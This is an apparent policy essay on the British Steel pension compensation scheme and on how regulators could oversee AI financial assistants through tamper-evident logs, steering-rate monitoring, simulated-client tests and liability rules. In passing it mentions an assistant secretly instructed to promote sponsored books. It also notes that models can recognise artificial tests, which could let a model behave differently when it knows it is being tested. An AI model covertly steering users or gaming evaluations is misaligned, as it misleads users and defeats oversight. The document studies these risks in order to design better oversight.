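For several years the FCA relied on members to complain, because it thought this would be the quickest way to compensate them. By April 2021 it had evidence that this was not working. It made rules for a compulsory compensation scheme in 2022, and the scheme opened in 2023, more than five years after the Time to Choose. The FCA says it first had to meet strict legal and evidential tests. The Commissioner thought the FCA could have moved sooner, when more firms still had insurance.

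In March 2026 the FCA said that at least £106 million had been offered to 1,870 former members, an average of about £57,000 each. Its longer reply to the Commissioner described the money as "secured", but this was the amount offered, not necessarily the amount paid. £106 million averages nearly £14,000 across the roughly 7,700 transfers, more than twice the £6,000 an adviser typically charged to arrange one.

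The number of people who received compensation offers is only about half the FCA's estimate of how many were badly advised. Some of those without offers probably had no loss under the compensation formula, which compares the pension pot with the cost of replacing the lost income on a given day.

Clients of failed firms had to rely on the FSCS, which limits what it pays each person. For Active Wealth's clients the limit was £50,000, and at least 231 of them had lost more than that. Some of the 231 must have come from outside the British Steel scheme, since the firm advised only 153 of that scheme's members to transfer. For firms that failed after April 2019 the limit was £85,000. If two people each lost £120,000, one could receive £50,000 and the other £85,000, depending on when their advisers' firms failed.

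### Why the money did not restore the pension

The FCA said the offers were meant to put members back where they would have been at retirement. The Commissioner objected to this description because cash cannot reproduce the security of a guaranteed income.

Compensation is the cost, on the day of the calculation, of an annuity matching the lost pension, minus the value of the member's pot. The amount depends heavily on bond yields. Suppose the invented 50-year-old member, who gave up £10,000 a year from age 65, has a pot of £160,000.

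| Real interest rate on the day | Cost of replacing the pension | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £220,000 | £60,000 |
| 1% | £169,000 | £9,000 |
| 2% | £131,000 | £0 |

The advice was equally bad in every row. The Commissioner noted that awards calculated on consecutive days could differ significantly.

If she could buy the annuity on the day she was paid, the differences would hardly matter, because a smaller award would buy the same income. But many former members were too young to buy one. Suppose she receives £9,000 when the rate is 1%, which brings her pot to £169,000. If the rate then falls to 0%, replacing the pension costs £220,000, and she is £51,000 short unless her investments have grown. If the rate rises to 2% instead, she has £38,000 more than she needs.

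She could reduce this risk by holding long-dated index-linked gilts, whose price rises when real rates fall. She would still have to manage the investments herself for 15 years, and she might live longer than the calculation assumed. The compensation repaid an estimated loss, but she was left with the investment and longevity risks that the employer used to bear.

A deferred annuity, in which an insurer promises an income that starts years later, would have taken those risks off her again. Outside groups discussed the idea with the FCA, but the talks remained exploratory.

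Any compensation scheme for AI assistants would be limited where users' choices are irreversible, because a payment made years later is a poor substitute for preventing the mistake. Records and monitoring therefore have to reveal a fault while most users can still change their minds.

### A log that the company cannot rewrite

The company that runs an AI assistant usually holds the transcripts of its conversations, and it may lose, shorten or edit them.

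One way round this is to let an independent body detect changes. When a conversation ends, the company's system would compute a hash, a short code that comes out different if anyone alters the text, and send it to the independent body with a serial number. The conversation could stay private. If the user complained ten years later, an investigator could recompute the hash to see whether the text had changed, and a gap in the serial numbers would show that a conversation was missing. The user should also get a copy, because otherwise the company could send the hash of a false version from the start.

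The visible conversation is not enough, because it would not show an instruction like the one in the bookshop experiment to promote sponsored books. A useful log would therefore include:

- the operator's instructions and the version of the model;
- any documents the assistant looked up;
- the adverts that appeared beside its answers;
- any payment that depended on what the user chose;
- any action the assistant took for the user.

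Such a log intrudes on users' privacy because people tell assistants about their health, debts and marriages. A pension mistake may take 20 or 30 years to appear, so the log would have to last about as long. The company could encrypt the text, let only the user or a court unlock it, and let users delete it after warning them that they might be destroying evidence for a future claim.

### Steering rates and simulated clients

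The FCA's market data showed that advisers were recommending transfers to 69% of the people they advised, but most of those people had already left their schemes by then. A company could calculate the equivalent figure for an AI assistant every day and publish it. Independent reviewers would first agree how to judge whether a conversation favours transferring, staying or neither. Software could then classify every conversation, and people could check a sample.

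Suppose an AI assistant has 10,000 conversations a month about giving up a defined benefit pension and favours a transfer in 10% of them, or about 33 a day. If a model update raises the rate to 15%, the daily count rises to about 50. Chance would rarely produce a jump that large, so the company could notice the change within a day or two. It would take several years to detect a change of the same size in an adviser who handles ten cases a year.

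A regulator cannot tell from a rate whether the recommendations were right, as the argument over the 69% showed, so specialists would also need to judge a random sample of conversations. The regulator should not set a target rate either, because a company could meet it by steering some users the wrong way.

Tests with simulated clients, such as a healthy man of 55 with no other savings, can find some faults before release. If the assistant never favours a transfer for him in 300 independent conversations, its true error rate for clients like him is probably below 1%, which may still be too high. If 29% of the 40,000 British Steel members who could transfer had used the same assistant, a 1% error rate would have affected 116 people. Showing that the rate is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without an error, which is feasible for software.

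The company should not write all the test cases, since it could train the assistant on them. Models can also recognise artificial tests, so an outside tester should base some cases on real conversations, with the users' permission and their details changed. The tester should repeat the tests after every update.

### Someone who can pay

An AI assistant cannot compensate anyone. According to the FCA's Mills Review, the Law Commission has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue them. A person or company has to accept responsibility, and users should know who that is before they rely on the assistant's answers.

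That company also needs enough money to pay compensation. On the earlier figures, an assistant that misled 5% of the British Steel members who consulted it would have misled about 580 people. If each was owed £57,000, the bill for a single fault would be about £33 million. A large AI developer could pay this, but a new company that built a pension assistant on someone else's model probably could not.

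Insurance helps less with AI advice than with human advice. An insurer that covers a hundred human advisers can expect a fairly steady number of claims, because most of their mistakes are independent. If it covers a hundred firms that use the same model, one fault could bring claims from all of them in the same month. The insurer might then fail or withdraw cover, as insurers did from many transfer advisers after 2018.

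A company's capital and insurance should therefore grow with the number of high-stakes conversations its assistant has, and a company that can't show enough of either should stop taking on new conversations of this kind. Such a rule would have restrained small advice firms in 2017. It would also raise costs and might keep smaller companies out. The FCA made this objection to stricter rules on advisers, but it carries less weight for irreversible choices, because a user who finds no assistant can usually keep the pension for now.

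### What the Mills Review and the FCA propose

Several of the seven recommendations the Mills Review made in July 2026 concern supervision. The review recommends that firms test their systems after release as well as before, and that they be able to show how their customers fared. It also suggests that the FCA build its own ability to assess models, so that it need not rely on what firms and developers tell it. To avoid turning this into certification, the review does not call for assistants to pass an independent test before release.

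The Mills Review also expects the FCA to use AI in supervision, to spot patterns that no single firm can see. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, firms would report data continuously instead of in periodic returns, while human supervisors would still make the key decisions. Steering rates could easily be included in such a system, which would correct the main weakness of the twice-yearly returns.

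For pension savers, the review's most important recommendation concerns the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need the FCA's permission and those that do not. UK regulation depends on what a firm does, not on what kind of firm it is. A general-purpose chatbot currently falls outside the FCA's remit, while a tool built to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, even though a steelworker could ask both the same question. The review asked the FCA to study this within three to six months, or by early January 2027. It warned that referral payments and paid placement could establish something much like regulated advice outside the perimeter before anyone adapts the rules. After the study, the FCA could clarify its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or do neither.

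In October 2026 the FCA said it was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice, which add no new requirements. It wants firms' reports of major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. In pensions, a near miss might be an assistant wrongly telling a thousand members that their scheme was about to collapse, and advisers correcting the mistake in time. The FCA also says firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others.

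The FCA also asked the providers of general-purpose chatbots for clear disclaimers. Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that 40% of young investors wrongly think the FCA regulates chatbots, so they would learn something new from a plain notice that no ombudsman or compensation scheme will help them. The notice would not give them anyone to claim against, and the experiments with labels suggest that it would do little to weaken the effect of bad advice.

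New laws look less likely. The Mills Review suggested that the FCA might ask the government for stronger powers over technology companies. But a senior FCA official said in October that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

In November the FCA set out expectations for AI agents, which can move money or arrange investments for their users. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that some agents may need authorisation at launch and others may come under regulation as they develop. Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the agents the firms use, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

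This would give users of an authorised agent a named company to hold responsible. It may do less for people with defined benefit pensions, because an assistant mainly influences them before they see an adviser. An assistant that talks but never moves money may fall outside the rules that would apply to an agent.
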